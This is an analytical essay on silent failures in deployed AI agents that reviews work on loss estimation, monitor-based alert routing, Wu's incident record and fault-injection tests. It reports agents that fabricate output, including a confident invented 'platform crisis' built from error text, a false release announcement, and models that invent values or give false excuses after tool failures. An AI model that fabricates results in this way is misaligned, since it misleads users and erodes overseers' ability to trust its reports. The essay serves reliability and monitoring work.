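A detection rating doesn't include time. A failure that runs for two days and one that runs for a year could both have a D of 9. Where failures cost money, it may be better to estimate the loss directly:

loss = events per day × loss per event × days until stopped

Suppose an agent makes 100 loud errors a day that cost $20 each, and an engineer stops them after an hour. The loss is 100 × $20 × 1/24, or about $83. A silent fault causes only five errors a day at the same $20 each, but it runs for 30 days before somebody notices and stops it, so the loss is 5 × $20 × 30, or $3,000. In this invented example, the silent fault does a twentieth of the damage per day but costs 36 times as much in total because it runs for so much longer.

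The last factor covers all the time until someone stops the fault, including both the silent period and the response time. If an alert arrives on the first day but nobody reads it for a month, the fault does as much harm in that month as it would have with no alert.

The formula also lets us compare remedies. Halving the silent fault's error rate cuts the loss to $1,500. A daily check that finds the fault after one day, followed by a prompt response, cuts it to $100, even though the error rate stays the same.

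These are losses for a single episode. If the loud fault recurs every week, it costs about $4,300 a year, more than a silent fault that happens once. An analyst who ranks failures over a year also needs to multiply each loss by the number of episodes.

Nobody knows these numbers for a silent fault in advance. If the analyst can only put the rate between 1 and 20 events a day and the duration between 7 and 90 days, the estimate runs from $140 to $36,000, which is too wide a range to rank the fault. But records from the next incident can narrow that range, whereas no incident can show whether a severity score of 7 was correct.

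A harder problem is that the formula assumes harm builds up steadily. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, the harm is immediate, and stopping the agent an hour later wouldn't undo it. It might be sensible to use severity first to pick out the failures nobody can undo, then rank the rest by estimated loss.

### Where the ratings come from

Manufacturers can base occurrence ratings on records of field failures in comparable products. Most agent operators have no such records, and published ratings are a weak substitute.

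In a September 2026 review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues rate 12 kinds of agent failure, five as Critical and seven as High. They describe the ratings as their own illustrative, unvalidated assessments. They considered how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had at the time, and how likely someone was to notice the failure before it caused harm.

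There are good reasons not to copy these ratings into a table. They don't rank failures very well if every failure is Critical or High. They also already include detectability, so an analyst who used them for severity and then multiplied by a detection rating would count detectability twice. And they are based on a typical high-stakes deployment. For example, an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old" is rated High, but in a company with hourly backups that might only be a nuisance.

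Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, published in July, try to replace at least some of this judgement with calculation. They start from a failure path, the route a fault takes through a system. In their example of a bank's agent, a corrupted record enters the data, distorts the agent's decision, meets a delayed review and ends up in the handling of a customer's loan. Each path gets a score for the risk that remains after controls:

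R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is how frequent the threat is, Rᵢ how reachable the system is, E how exploitable it is, S the severity of the final outcome, and A how much the harm widens along the way. K is the effectiveness of the controls and is the one term calculated, using a Markov model that treats the system as moving at random, at set rates, between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. K is the probability of reaching catastrophe by a deadline without the controls, divided by the probability with them. For a simulated warehouse robot, K is 1.527, and the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 77 per cent to 50.6 per cent.

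The other five terms are default or expert-assigned values. The robot scores 2,563,283 and the bank's agent 966,412. Karim and colleagues say that the scores aren't calibrated to money or physical loss and are only good for comparison. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, but almost all of that difference comes from the values assigned for severity and amplification, which together differ by a factor of 2.64. K is still useful for comparing controls on the same path, if someone can measure the rates that go into it. Karim and colleagues have so far shown the method only in simulated scenarios.

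The paper also separately penalizes the time a system spends in a degraded state that nobody can observe, which is close to the silent period. In the 0.75-second simulations of the robot and the bank's agent, this penalty adds almost nothing to the score. In a hospital scenario simulated over a 12-hour shift, it is the largest part of the score. The penalty's weight is a choice, so these results can't establish how much silence matters, but they are a reason to include duration in any rating of an agent.

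### Severity levels tied to responses

For an operator with live alerts, deciding whether to call someone is more urgent than ranking a list. Boston and colleagues designed their alert-sorting method for this decision.

They take their four severity levels from the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. An analyst pairs a severity category with a probability level, from frequent to improbable, and looks up the risk in a matrix. A catastrophic hazard with a remote probability is a Serious risk, while a marginal one that happens occasionally is Medium. The matrix therefore ranks the rare catastrophe above the moderate fault, whereas neither the RPN nor Action Priority did so in the earlier example. A catastrophic hazard never falls below Medium unless the designers eliminate it, and training or warnings don't count as elimination. The matrix doesn't include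 detection.

Boston and colleagues rewrite the levels for agents and attach a response to each:

| Level | Consequence in *MIL-STD-882E* | Consequence for an agent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more | The whole process loses its integrity | Escalate at once and halt automated processing |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Materially wrong results, or missed significant findings | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
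| 3, Marginal | Lost working days, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling and quality review |
| 4, Negligible | Injury without lost working days, or a loss under $100,000 | Minimal effect on operations | Handle automatically or defer |

The standard also covers environmental damage. Its money thresholds suit weapons programmes. A small shop would need its own figures, because a loss that the Department of Defense would class as negligible could put it out of business.

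Their full method divides risk into severity, probability and exposure. Exposure means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, and it replaces detection in the RPN. This is reasonable for sorting alerts, because a monitor has already detected something when an alert exists. But the method can't rank a failure that no monitor catches, so an operator would still need detection ratings in the original table.

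### A test on an audit agent

Boston and colleagues tried the method on an agent for an audit procedure that looks for unrecorded liabilities and relevant events after the accounting period. They generated 120 bundles of synthetic documents. Each bundle covered a different fictional manufacturer and contained ten related files, such as invoices, purchase orders, shipping papers and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean. Each of the other 100 had one planted error in a total, unit price, quantity, supplier detail or date, at one of four levels of difficulty. The agent also processed a clean version of each of those 100, for a total of 220 runs.

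The agent had two defects known beforehand. It identified each document's type on arrival but didn't pass the information on, so a later step read every document as an invoice. The step meant to compare documents with one another never received any others to compare, yet it returned "pass" every time, and the agent reported no findings for any document. This is a silent failure to an auditor who reads only the agent's report, because they can't tell whether the check found no problems or had nothing to compare.

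The monitors worked from the agent's telemetry, the record of what each step did. Some applied fixed rules. Others flagged values that were unusually far from the average, in most cases by more than two standard deviations, either within a run or against the other runs. None used a language model as a judge. They produced 10,453 findings:

| What the monitors flagged | Findings | Level | Destination |
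|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted data with no proper basis in the document | 10,057 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Other unusual extraction results within a run | 79 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual timing of a stage | 74 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Extraction much less complete than in other runs | 23 | 2 | A person |
| Fewer documents processed than expected | 220 | 2 | A person |

Only 243 findings went to people, a 43-fold cut in what they had to look at.

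That number needs a good deal of qualification, because the 220 findings about missing documents came from a fault in the test simulator. The simulator had counted hidden files that Apple's operating system creates alongside ordinary ones, so it expected 20 documents in each bundle instead of ten, and the monitor fired once in every run. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but in the main text they still present the finding as a gap in the integration of the agent's system. They calculate that the cut would be 445-fold without these findings. That larger ratio isn't very reassuring when nine in ten of the alerts that reached people concerned the test simulator.

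The severity levels also came from the monitors, each of which had a level assigned in advance, so the routing in effect depended only on which monitor had fired. The monitor behind the 10,057 findings had level 3, for degraded but usable results. But those findings were signs that the agent was reading every document as an invoice, one of the two defects that left it unable to report any of the 100 planted errors. Under the paper's own definitions, an agent that misses significant findings has a Critical failure, yet the rules sent all these alerts to automatic tracking, with no human review.

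An engineer would probably notice about 46 near-identical alerts in every run, and Boston and colleagues do interpret them as evidence of the defect, but they already knew it was there. Their method begins by grouping related findings into classes, and rating the whole group by its worst effect would have put the defect in front of a person. The reported figures, however, count findings one at a time. The 43-fold cut therefore measures how many alerts the rules kept from people, but not whether those were the right ones. An operator would have to sample the tracked alerts to find out.

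The experiment routed failures by severity alone and did not test the rest of the risk calculation, because a single synthetic test couldn't supply realistic values for probability and exposure. Only severity levels 2 and 3 occurred, so nothing triggered the rule to halt processing. The results cover one agent and one audit procedure, with no production data. Four of the paper's five authors work for Reins AI, a company whose business is making agents reliable.

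### How structural defects hid the planted errors

Boston and colleagues had expected the monitors' output to vary differently on runs with planted errors, but across the 100 pairs of runs, they could not tell the runs with errors from those without. This negative result is more useful than the 43-fold cut.

They attribute this to how uniformly the agent failed. If it reads a shipping document as an invoice, the monitors flag the same problems whether or not the quantities are right. The result should hold for defects that affect every document in the same way. A defect that affects only some documents, such as one that cuts off long ones, should hide errors in those and leave errors in the others visible, but they did not test this. Because they chose an agent with severe defects, the experiment shows that masking can be complete but not how common it is among deployed agents.

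If it does occur, it undermines the ratings. An analyst who used these monitors to rate the occurrence of arithmetic errors would have reached the same rating whether the documents had no errors or one in every bundle. The number of events per day in the loss formula would be wrong for the same reason.

Boston and colleagues predict that once someone repairs the extraction step, its alerts will fall from 45.7 a run to nearly zero and the monitor that compares runs will begin to pick up errors in the task itself, but they have not yet followed a system through such a repair. The equivalent for the shop with the refund agent would be an order lookup that always comes back empty. The agent then refuses every refund, so no second payment goes out, and the shop's records appear to justify an occurrence rating of 1 for duplicate payments. That rating is wrong once an engineer repairs the lookup,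 but it will stay in the table until someone rates the row again.

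## How an agent's failures become silent

An operator can rate a failure again only after learning that it happened. The most detailed record of unnoticed agent failures comes from a personal assistant that Wu (2026) runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The assistant has been in continuous use since March 2026. Its 40 or so scheduled jobs collect papers and notes, process them with language models from eight providers, and send the results to the user. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, each a small program that checks one piece of code, and a daily audit with 827 more checks.

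Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the system's indicators showed normal operation, and traced each one to its causes. Wu counts a failure as silent if nobody received a signal they could act on, so a failure that triggers an alert can still count if the alert gives no clue to the cause. Two or three of the incidents are borderline for that reason.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the assistant, investigate the incidents and write up the results. Anyone can check the dates and test counts against the public code, but the causal explanations are harder to check, and no independent annotator reviewed how Wu and Claude sorted the incidents. The five categories are therefore more useful as a list of mechanisms than as a count of how common each one is.

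### Five mechanisms

Some failures begin in the machine an agent runs on, outside the agent's own code. A platform quirk stopped the assistant's watchdog, the program that raises an alarm when other jobs go wrong, and it stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. Such faults appear only on the computer where the system runs, so the same code passes when a developer tests it elsewhere.

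Other silent failures come from a false assumption in the design. One program split a model's reply into fields by counting lines, assuming that every item took exactly three. When the model occasionally left a line out, every later field moved up one place, and users received messages with a separator string where the title should have been. Each line was still valid text, so the program raised no error. The fix was to find each field by name instead of position.

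In a third group of failures, part of the system reports an error, but the report gets lost or loses its meaning on the way. An evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had been failing, so the assistant had switched to a fallback, and the daytime jobs had used up the fallback's free quota. The provider's reply included this explanation, but one program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next didn't read the contents, and the last cut what remained to a code and a short phrase. Strictly this was a loud failure, because an alert arrived, but the alert didn't show what to fix.

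The audit also missed errors because its summary counted checks that ended in "fail" but not those that ended in "error". When a check crashed, the summary left it out, and the audit reported that all its rules held. In a later case, the audit program looked for each check's code in a particular field, but 67 checks stored theirs in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran an empty string, which can't fail, so all 67 passed for months.

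Fabrication is the fourth mechanism. A model, or sometimes an ordinary program, turns an error into plausible output.

The largest group, with eight incidents, consists mostly of forgotten operational steps. Wu added a new analysis job and marked it as enabled in the job list, but nobody ran the command that puts a job on the computer's schedule. Two runs due at 22:30 never took place, and the user noticed after 48 hours. Three small bugs helped hide the omission. For example, the program that installs scheduled jobs could report success when the computer had rejected the entry. A job that never starts also writes no log, so there was no error to find. This is a real case of the refund shop's missing reconciliation job. Wu responded with a program that compares the declared jobs with the actual schedule. For the first week it only raised alerts, and after that it could add missing entries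 itself.

### Instruments with the same fault

The longest silent failure in the record lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk kept failing with a permission error, and over several weeks Wu tested and rejected six explanations, from the disk's format to a loose connection. The cause was a macOS privacy rule that by default denies scheduled programs full access to the disk.

The diagnostic tools ran under the same rule. When Wu used them to list open files, permissions and disk snapshots, macOS refused them too, and they returned empty output. The diagnosis program recorded this as "normal/empty", so a refusal looked like evidence that no programs were conflicting. The cause appeared in the operating system's log, which records such refusals. Wu has since made the tools capture error messages separately and label a denial as a denial.

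The fault had disabled both the backup and the tools an engineer would need to find the permission problem quickly. This makes it awkward to score in a failure table, because an analyst might reasonably give the backup row a good detection score on the assumption that those tools would work.

Alarms can fail together in much the same way. During a nine-hour outage of the gateway that carries the assistant's messages, a quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the emergency one. A second monitor logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Alerts about the gateway now use a route that doesn't depend on it.

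### From a bad character to an invented crisis

The clearest fabrication came from a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. It works in two stages. In the first, a model extracts findings from the notes, and in the second, a model combines the findings into an analysis. One night the job went wrong as follows:

1. Some text collected from the web contained a Unicode surrogate, half of a two-part character code, which isn't valid by itself.
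2. The function that writes requests to the model stopped with an error when it reached the bad character. This left a truncated request, which went out anyway.
3. The adapter, the program that passes requests on to the model providers, could not read the fragment and returned error 400, the web's code for a malformed request.
4. The job's logging function printed the error on standard output, the channel from which the job also read its findings. The job therefore stored the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it came from the notes.
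5. The second-stage model, which had instructions to find connections, received a set of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no crisis. The result is a fabricated success, which Wu calls "fail-plausible". The user received a false account with no hint of a fault, whereas in a gray failure the user can see the problem.

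Wu's job had in effect removed the error status and kept the text, so the second-stage model received the words "HTTP Error 400" in the place meant for findings, with nothing to mark them as a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a mark matters, using tools that never returned a usable value. Under a typical deployment prompt, the main model tested gave no dishonest answers when the tool's reply had an error status. When the status was "ok", the model invented a value, passed on a useless one or gave a false excuse in up to 45.3 per cent of cases, depending on what was wrong with the contents.

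Wu's most effective repair was to send the log messages to standard error, a separate channel that the job doesn't read as data. The change took one redirection symbol. Wu also cleaned up invalid characters and added prompt instructions against inventing facts, but treats these instructions as the last layer of defence and doesn't claim they are sufficient.

Ordinary code can also fabricate a success. When the model call failed in a weekly review job, the job switched to a simple text filter, which sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. The job recorded in its status file that the model had run, as it did on every run. The result looked good enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

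True information can also produce a false report if nobody labels it. A model writing an evening digest received a list of papers relevant to the user's project. It inferred that the project had shipped and announced a public release, with a version number that existed only in the project's internal notes. DeLong, in *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*, describes a similar case on another OpenClaw installation. A scheduled job twice reported that it had no new briefs to send, then announced as newly completed a brief that had been there since 3 July. DeLong found the error by reading the messages.

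Another of Wu's cases suggests that fabricated output is not always false. A system alert had ended up in the chat history as an ordinary message. About 36 minutes later, the user asked about something else. The model replied that it had received the follow-up task and, with no basis, told the user to give a scheduling program full disk access. Weeks later, the backup investigation showed that disk access for scheduled programs was a real problem elsewhere in the system. Anyone who judged the reply by whether it turned out to be right would have missed that the model had made it up.

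### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three types. The trigger starts the incident, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer stops people from seeing it. In the invented crisis, the trigger was the bad character, and the amplifier was the shared channel, which let error text in among the findings. The concealer seems to have been the lack of any test for whether a stored finding came from a note, so the model's fluent text went out like any other digest.

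If Wu had only removed the bad characters, the nightly job would have worked again and the repair would have looked complete. But a provider can also return an error when a quota runs out, a password expires or a server is overloaded. Any of those messages could have entered the findings by the same route and become another analysis. There are too many possible causes of error messages to list, but the design has a limited number of places where an error message can pass for data.

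A repair can stop too early. Wu fixed a script that used a code library without loading it, but the lesson was recorded only as a change to that one file. Two days later, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight scripts at once. The mistake caused an error in all eight, but each had a guard that let it continue after errors, so the scripts skipped the new validation code and kept running. The guards hid the errors, and every test passed.

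Wu attributes every recurrence to a fix that dealt only with the trigger. For the more successful fixes, Wu also wrote the lesson down as a general rule, such as "diagnostics go to standard error", and then wrote a scanner that searches all the code for violations. By the end of the study there were 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no failure covered by a scanner had come back. That's encouraging, but the record covers only eight weeks, so some of these rules had very little time to fail.

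New safeguards can also cause new failures. A helper that retried failed commands passed on an exit code that silently stopped 20 other scripts halfway through. The program that compares declared jobs with the schedule caused three incidents, including duplicate entries that kept returning, until Wu barred it from changing anything. Silent failures continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the study, but none took the same form as an earlier one.

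Analysts will tend to enter triggers in the cause column of an ordinary failure table, because the trigger comes first in the last incident report. For example, the refund shop's table lists an expired password as the cause of the missing reconciliation job. If the table also listed the concealer, which is that the job sends no email when it finds no mismatches, the entry would cover a full disk or a deleted schedule too.

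### How long the failures lasted and who noticed

Wu reports silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days, although the nine-hour gateway outage was shorter. The 13-hour case began when the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as a scratch file. The framework reserved that name for a control file, and any text in it instructed the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The gateway deletes those acknowledgements before it sends a message, so for 13 hours the user wrote to the assistant and got no reply.

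How long a failure stayed silent had little to do with how complicated the code was. A bug in ordinary code usually shows up in a test or on the next run. The failures that stayed silent longest were in permissions, schedules and monitors, where no test runs and nobody routinely looks. Wu estimates that noticing a silent failure takes ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, so faster repairs would hardly reduce the loss. The range is probably too low, because the record can't include failures that were still silent when the study ended.

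A person reading the assistant's output found about 70 per cent of the failures. Typically the user noticed that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and says this still finds more failures than the automated checks do. A daily review by a language model has also found faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in the reviewer itself, but it reported a truncation that didn't exist.

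Unit tests found almost none of the silent incidents. Wu points out that this is partly true by definition, because any fault the tests caught never became a silent incident. The record also excludes loud crashes, so we can't tell from it what proportion of all faults the tests caught, and the 4,286 tests may well have prevented a great many. But it does show that a large number of passing tests is poor evidence that the output is right. Wu's *Why Enterprise AI Needs Ontology Before It Needs More Models* reports that two months earlier, the same system had 610 tests, all passing, on the night a paper digest arrived four hours early and the nightly analysis didn't arrive at all.

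The 70 per cent is a rough estimate from one system with an unusually attentive user, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A lower share is expected there, because the study covers cloud services rather than agents, and their incidents presumably include many outages that a monitor detects easily. A user who never reads the output closely would find fewer failures than Wu did, and the rest would stay silent for longer.

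### What the audit anticipated

Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and asked whether the audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. Wu also asked whether the guards added afterwards would block the same kind of failure:

| Question | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The existing audit could have caught it fully | 0 |
| The existing audit gave a partial warning | 2 |
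| The failure concerned something no check had ever covered | 12 |
| Later guards block at least half of the same kind of failure | 13 |

Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. The audit's figure of zero needs the same caution as the figure for unit tests. A fault that the audit fully caught would not have become a silent incident, so a sample of silent incidents will always make the audit look ineffective. An earlier version of the claim is weaker still. Wu reported in May that the audit had prevented no failures in "unknown dimensions" over 45 days, which is true almost by definition, since a dimension that the audit covers is not unknown.

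The 12 incidents that no existing check covered are more informative. They suggest that most of the gaps were whole subjects nobody had thought of, rather than badly written checks. Running the same checks more often would not have caught these incidents.

The 13 is also less solid than it looks, because it reflects the operators' judgement of what the guards would do, not recurrences that the guards actually stopped. The judgement is more credible because Wu tested each new guard by introducing the fault it was meant to catch, confirming that the guard raised an alarm, and then removing the fault. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way, after planting a fault for a newly written rule and seeing the check pass anyway. The tests also exposed guards that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

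In a larger exercise, Wu tried 16 destructive scenarios on the live code. Ten replayed known incidents and six probed suspected weak points. The guards caught all 16, but only after the six had led Wu to add more guards. The result therefore shows that Wu repaired the gaps the exercise found, but it doesn't measure how well the guards would handle new scenarios.

This doesn't test FMEA, because Wu's audit grew mostly out of past incidents. Nobody had gone through the assistant step by step, written down what each part was for, and asked how it could fail. An analyst who did so might have thought of some of the 12. For example, they could have listed "store only findings that come from the notes" as a function, and error text in the store is an obvious way for that to fail. But it's hard to believe anyone would have thought of a scratch file whose name silences the assistant.

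It seems best to treat a list written in advance as a first draft. The people who maintain it need to add to it after each incident and have some way to find failures that no row describes. In Wu's case, that was mostly a person reading the results. An analyst should also give a row a good (low) detection score only after someone has planted the fault and seen the alarm. Before the sabotage, an analyst would have given the rows behind those 67 checks a 2 or a 3, when the correct score was close to 10.

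### Is silent failure inevitable?

In *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, published the same month, Liu (2026) argues more strongly that silent failures "are not implementation defects" but unavoidable results of how language-based agents work. Liu lists 22 properties of such systems, including that natural language is ambiguous, that models choose their words partly at random, and that an agent loses information each time it compresses its memory or passes a message on. Small errors therefore accumulate, and the system must decline unless something outside the agents corrects them.

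Liu expresses this as a law of growing disorder, or "entropy":

S(t) = S₀ × e^(αt)

S₀ is the initial disorder, t is the number of rounds of interaction, and α is the growth rate. S is a weighted average of how far agents fall short in passing on information faithfully, doing tasks accurately, and remembering facts consistently. Liu puts α at about 0.0046 per round, so disorder would double every 150 rounds and reach ten times its initial value after 500.

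The formula can't hold for long. Each shortfall lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, so S can never exceed 1. Under the formula, disorder that started at 0.1 would reach that maximum after about 500 rounds and then keep rising. At best, the formula could describe the early part of a curve that later flattens.

The paper also gives inconsistent values for α. Its figure uses 0.040 for an unprotected system, nearly nine times the value in the text. The figure uses 0.008 for a fully protected system, so if the text were right, the unprotected system would decline more slowly than the protected one.

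Most of the 40,000 trials don't measure decline over time. The relay tests, in which one agent passes information to another, compare about 3,000 trials with about 10,000. In one scenario, 87.40 per cent of the information survived in the smaller set and 87.36 per cent in the larger. This shows that the estimate is stable, but not whether a system gets worse as it runs, because the extra trials are not extra rounds of use.

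Another test varied the length of the chain. Consistency was 87.4 per cent after two steps, 74.1 after three, 51.8 after five and 23.5 after ten. This loss over long chains of agents is real and worrying. But disorder rose by about 13 percentage points a step at first and by less than 6 a step between the fifth and the tenth, so its growth slowed, whereas exponential growth would speed up.

The tests of simultaneous access also fit poorly with Liu's theory, which holds that more complex systems decay faster. When programs read and wrote the same data without protection, 34.15 per cent of it became corrupt with two programs, but only 7.19 per cent with ten. When all the programs were writing, corruption did rise with their number, to more than 98 per cent, but lost writes are a familiar problem in ordinary software without a language model.

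Liu also found that a protocol in which sender and receiver confirm each message preserved all the information in the relay tests, and that protection removed all the corruption in the access tests. These results are evidence against the claim that decline is inevitable. Liu replies that such controls come from outside the agents and only delay the decline. But nearly all deployed agents already have ordinary code around them, so a law about agents without such code has little relevance to deployed agents.

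One set of Liu's figures covers a system over more than 200 consecutive sessions. The agents' average adherence to their operating rules fell from 94 per cent in the first ten sessions to 61 per cent in the last 20 or so. If the scoring was sound, an operator should take this decline seriously. But Liu doesn't explain how the scoring worked, and two averages can't show whether rule-breaking grew exponentially, grew linearly or jumped after a single bad change.

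Liu's argument that the failures can't be bugs because they recur under identical conditions is also flawed. Bugs in ordinary code recur in the same way, and engineers normally try to reproduce a fault because repetition helps them find the cause.

Liu's main example was a bug of this kind. *Channel Fracture* (2026) reports that scheduled agents in the Hermes Agent framework could not write to another agent's memory. The developers had hard-coded skip_memory=True in the scheduler to keep scheduled instructions out of users' memories. Two other ways of writing to the same memory worked. The failure was not fully silent, because the job's output showed that the memory tool was disabled. In the later paper, Liu uses "channel fracture" for a gradual loss of information between agents, which differs from a setting that blocks every write.

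Wu's record is better evidence on this question. New silent failures appeared at a roughly constant rate, not an exponentially growing one, so an operator should expect them to continue. Wu thinks that incidents became less frequent after a decision to remove duplicated parts of the system, though other changes could explain that. Every incident Wu describes had a particular cause, and many of the repairs were short.

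Liu recommends that ordinary code enforce any rule about actions nobody can undo, because an agent may lose a rule that exists only in its prompt or memory. This advice is sound even without the law. A program that blocks file deletion unless there is a verified backup works regardless of what the agent remembers. But Wu's 67 empty checks were also ordinary code, so someone still has to test the program by trying to delete a file that has no verified backup.

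## Whether agents notice when their tools fail

When a tool returns a bad result, the agent that called it has the first chance to catch it. Wu's invented crisis shows that an agent can miss a bad result, but one incident doesn't show how often that happens. Researchers measure this by fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a known fault and record what the agent does.

Four separate abilities help an agent deal with a tool failure. Suppose the refund agent looks up a customer's order and gets somebody else's. It might notice that the customer number is wrong, change its plan and search by email address, recover so that the right refund goes out, or avoid repeating a call that has already proved useless. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, one that routinely retries every lookup can recover without noticing anything. If the refund never goes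 out, the shop needs to know whether the agent missed the problem or noticed it but couldn't work around it, because the repairs are different.

### Four faults and six models

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measures the four abilities separately. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose environments are small programs that keep track of their own state, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking service. Kraishan drew 24 multi-step tasks from 312 suitable ones and put a layer of code between the agent and its tools. In each faulty trial, this layer injected one of four faults:

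- a timeout error
- a message that the tool is no longer available
- an error about an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter
- a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing

Each fault occurred once, usually within the first few calls. It gave the agent a wrong value but left the underlying data correct.

The six models are three matched pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair has a reasoning model, which generates reasoning before it answers, and an "instruct" model, which answers directly. Every model attempted every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 240 trials per model. The two Claude models together did another 480 trials with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because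 the agent didn't call the affected tool, and analysed the other 1,694.

Noticing is hard to measure because it has to be inferred from what the agent writes. Kraishan used a separate language model as a judge, giving it one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, but not whether there was a fault. The judge decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's answers. Agreement was poor (κ = .47) under a three-way scheme that tried to identify agents that explained an anomaly away. With a yes-or-no label, the two agreed on 85.9 per cent of the 92 trials that both had labelled (κ = .69). That is good enough to compare conditions, but the two still disagreed on about one trial in seven, and there was only one human coder.

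### Error messages and wrong values

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |

Agents noticed 91.3 per cent of the loud faults, which came with an explicit error, and 58.8 per cent of the wrong values. They noticed the three kinds of loud fault at rates within one percentage point of each other, even though those faults call for quite different responses. Timing doesn't explain the gap between loud faults and wrong values, since timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step.

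In the last row, agents reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the agents that reported a wrong value would probably have complained about a correct one too. If false reports are equally common in both conditions, agents really noticed (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44 per cent, of the wrong values. This correction is rough because Kraishan took the false reports from the midpoint of fault-free runs, while most of the wrong values came earlier.

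Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel rather than to the content of a result. This fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that their main model stopped giving dishonest answers once the tool's reply had an error status. But the conclusion is a little too strong, because the rate of noticing was still 32 points above the false-report rate when content was the only clue. Some of the wrong values may also have been impossible to notice. An agent can tell that a fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list has lost an item if the list was longer a moment ago. But if a share price comes back 30 per cent too high and the agent has never looked it up before, the agent may have nothing to compare it with. Kraishan doesn't separate misses caused by carelessness from those caused by a lack of evidence.

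The reason makes little difference to a failure table. An analyst can usually mark explicit errors as loud to the agent, but should mark plausible wrong values as silent to it, even though the agent will sometimes catch them.

### Reasoning models acted more and noticed less

In Kraishan's matched pairs, the reasoning models noticed bad results 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. Recovery didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

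The Qwen pair accounts for much of this, with a 16.6-point drop in noticing. Whether Claude's 6.2-point drop is significant depends on the statistical model, and DeepSeek's 4.0-point drop could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness never ran.

The way noticing was measured may also explain this result. The judge worked from what the agent said, so an agent that identified the fault while deliberating but tried something else without mentioning it could count as not noticing. This would lower the measured rate of noticing and raise the rate of changes of plan, which is the pattern Kraishan found. Kraishan acknowledges that unspoken noticing goes uncounted, but doesn't test whether this affects reasoning models more. The result is therefore a good reason not to pay for a reasoning model purely as a safeguard against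 tool faults, but weaker evidence that deliberation makes agents less observant.

### Why recovery needs a baseline

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in exactly the state the same model had reached on the same task without a fault. This is fairer than comparing the final state with the official answer, since a model that can't do the task even without a fault shouldn't count as failing to recover.

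But language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can do the same task differently from one run to the next. Kraishan found that pairs of fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 84.4 per cent for the Claude instruct model and 41.7 per cent for three of the others.

Agents reached the reference state in 59.6 per cent of trials with a timeout, less than four points below the 63.3 per cent baseline and within the normal variation between runs. Without the baseline, that result would suggest that a single timeout ruined four tasks in ten. The effects of the renamed parameter and the wrong value were also within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 per cent. Kraishan says this is because no retry can bring back a lost tool, but also says that calls after a fault behave normally. It's therefore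 unclear whether the agents lost the tool for good or gave up on one that had come back.

The 60.4 per cent recovery rate for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because a test that compares only end states would count some failures as full recoveries. If an agent reads the wrong delivery date and passes it on, for example, the customer gets false information but the order records are still correct.

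Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when agents noticed the fault. The ratio fell to about 1.3, and could be due to chance, once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. The raw recovery rates were almost identical, at 55.6 per cent when agents noticed the fault and 55.7 per cent when they didn't, but they are misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least damaging to the end state.

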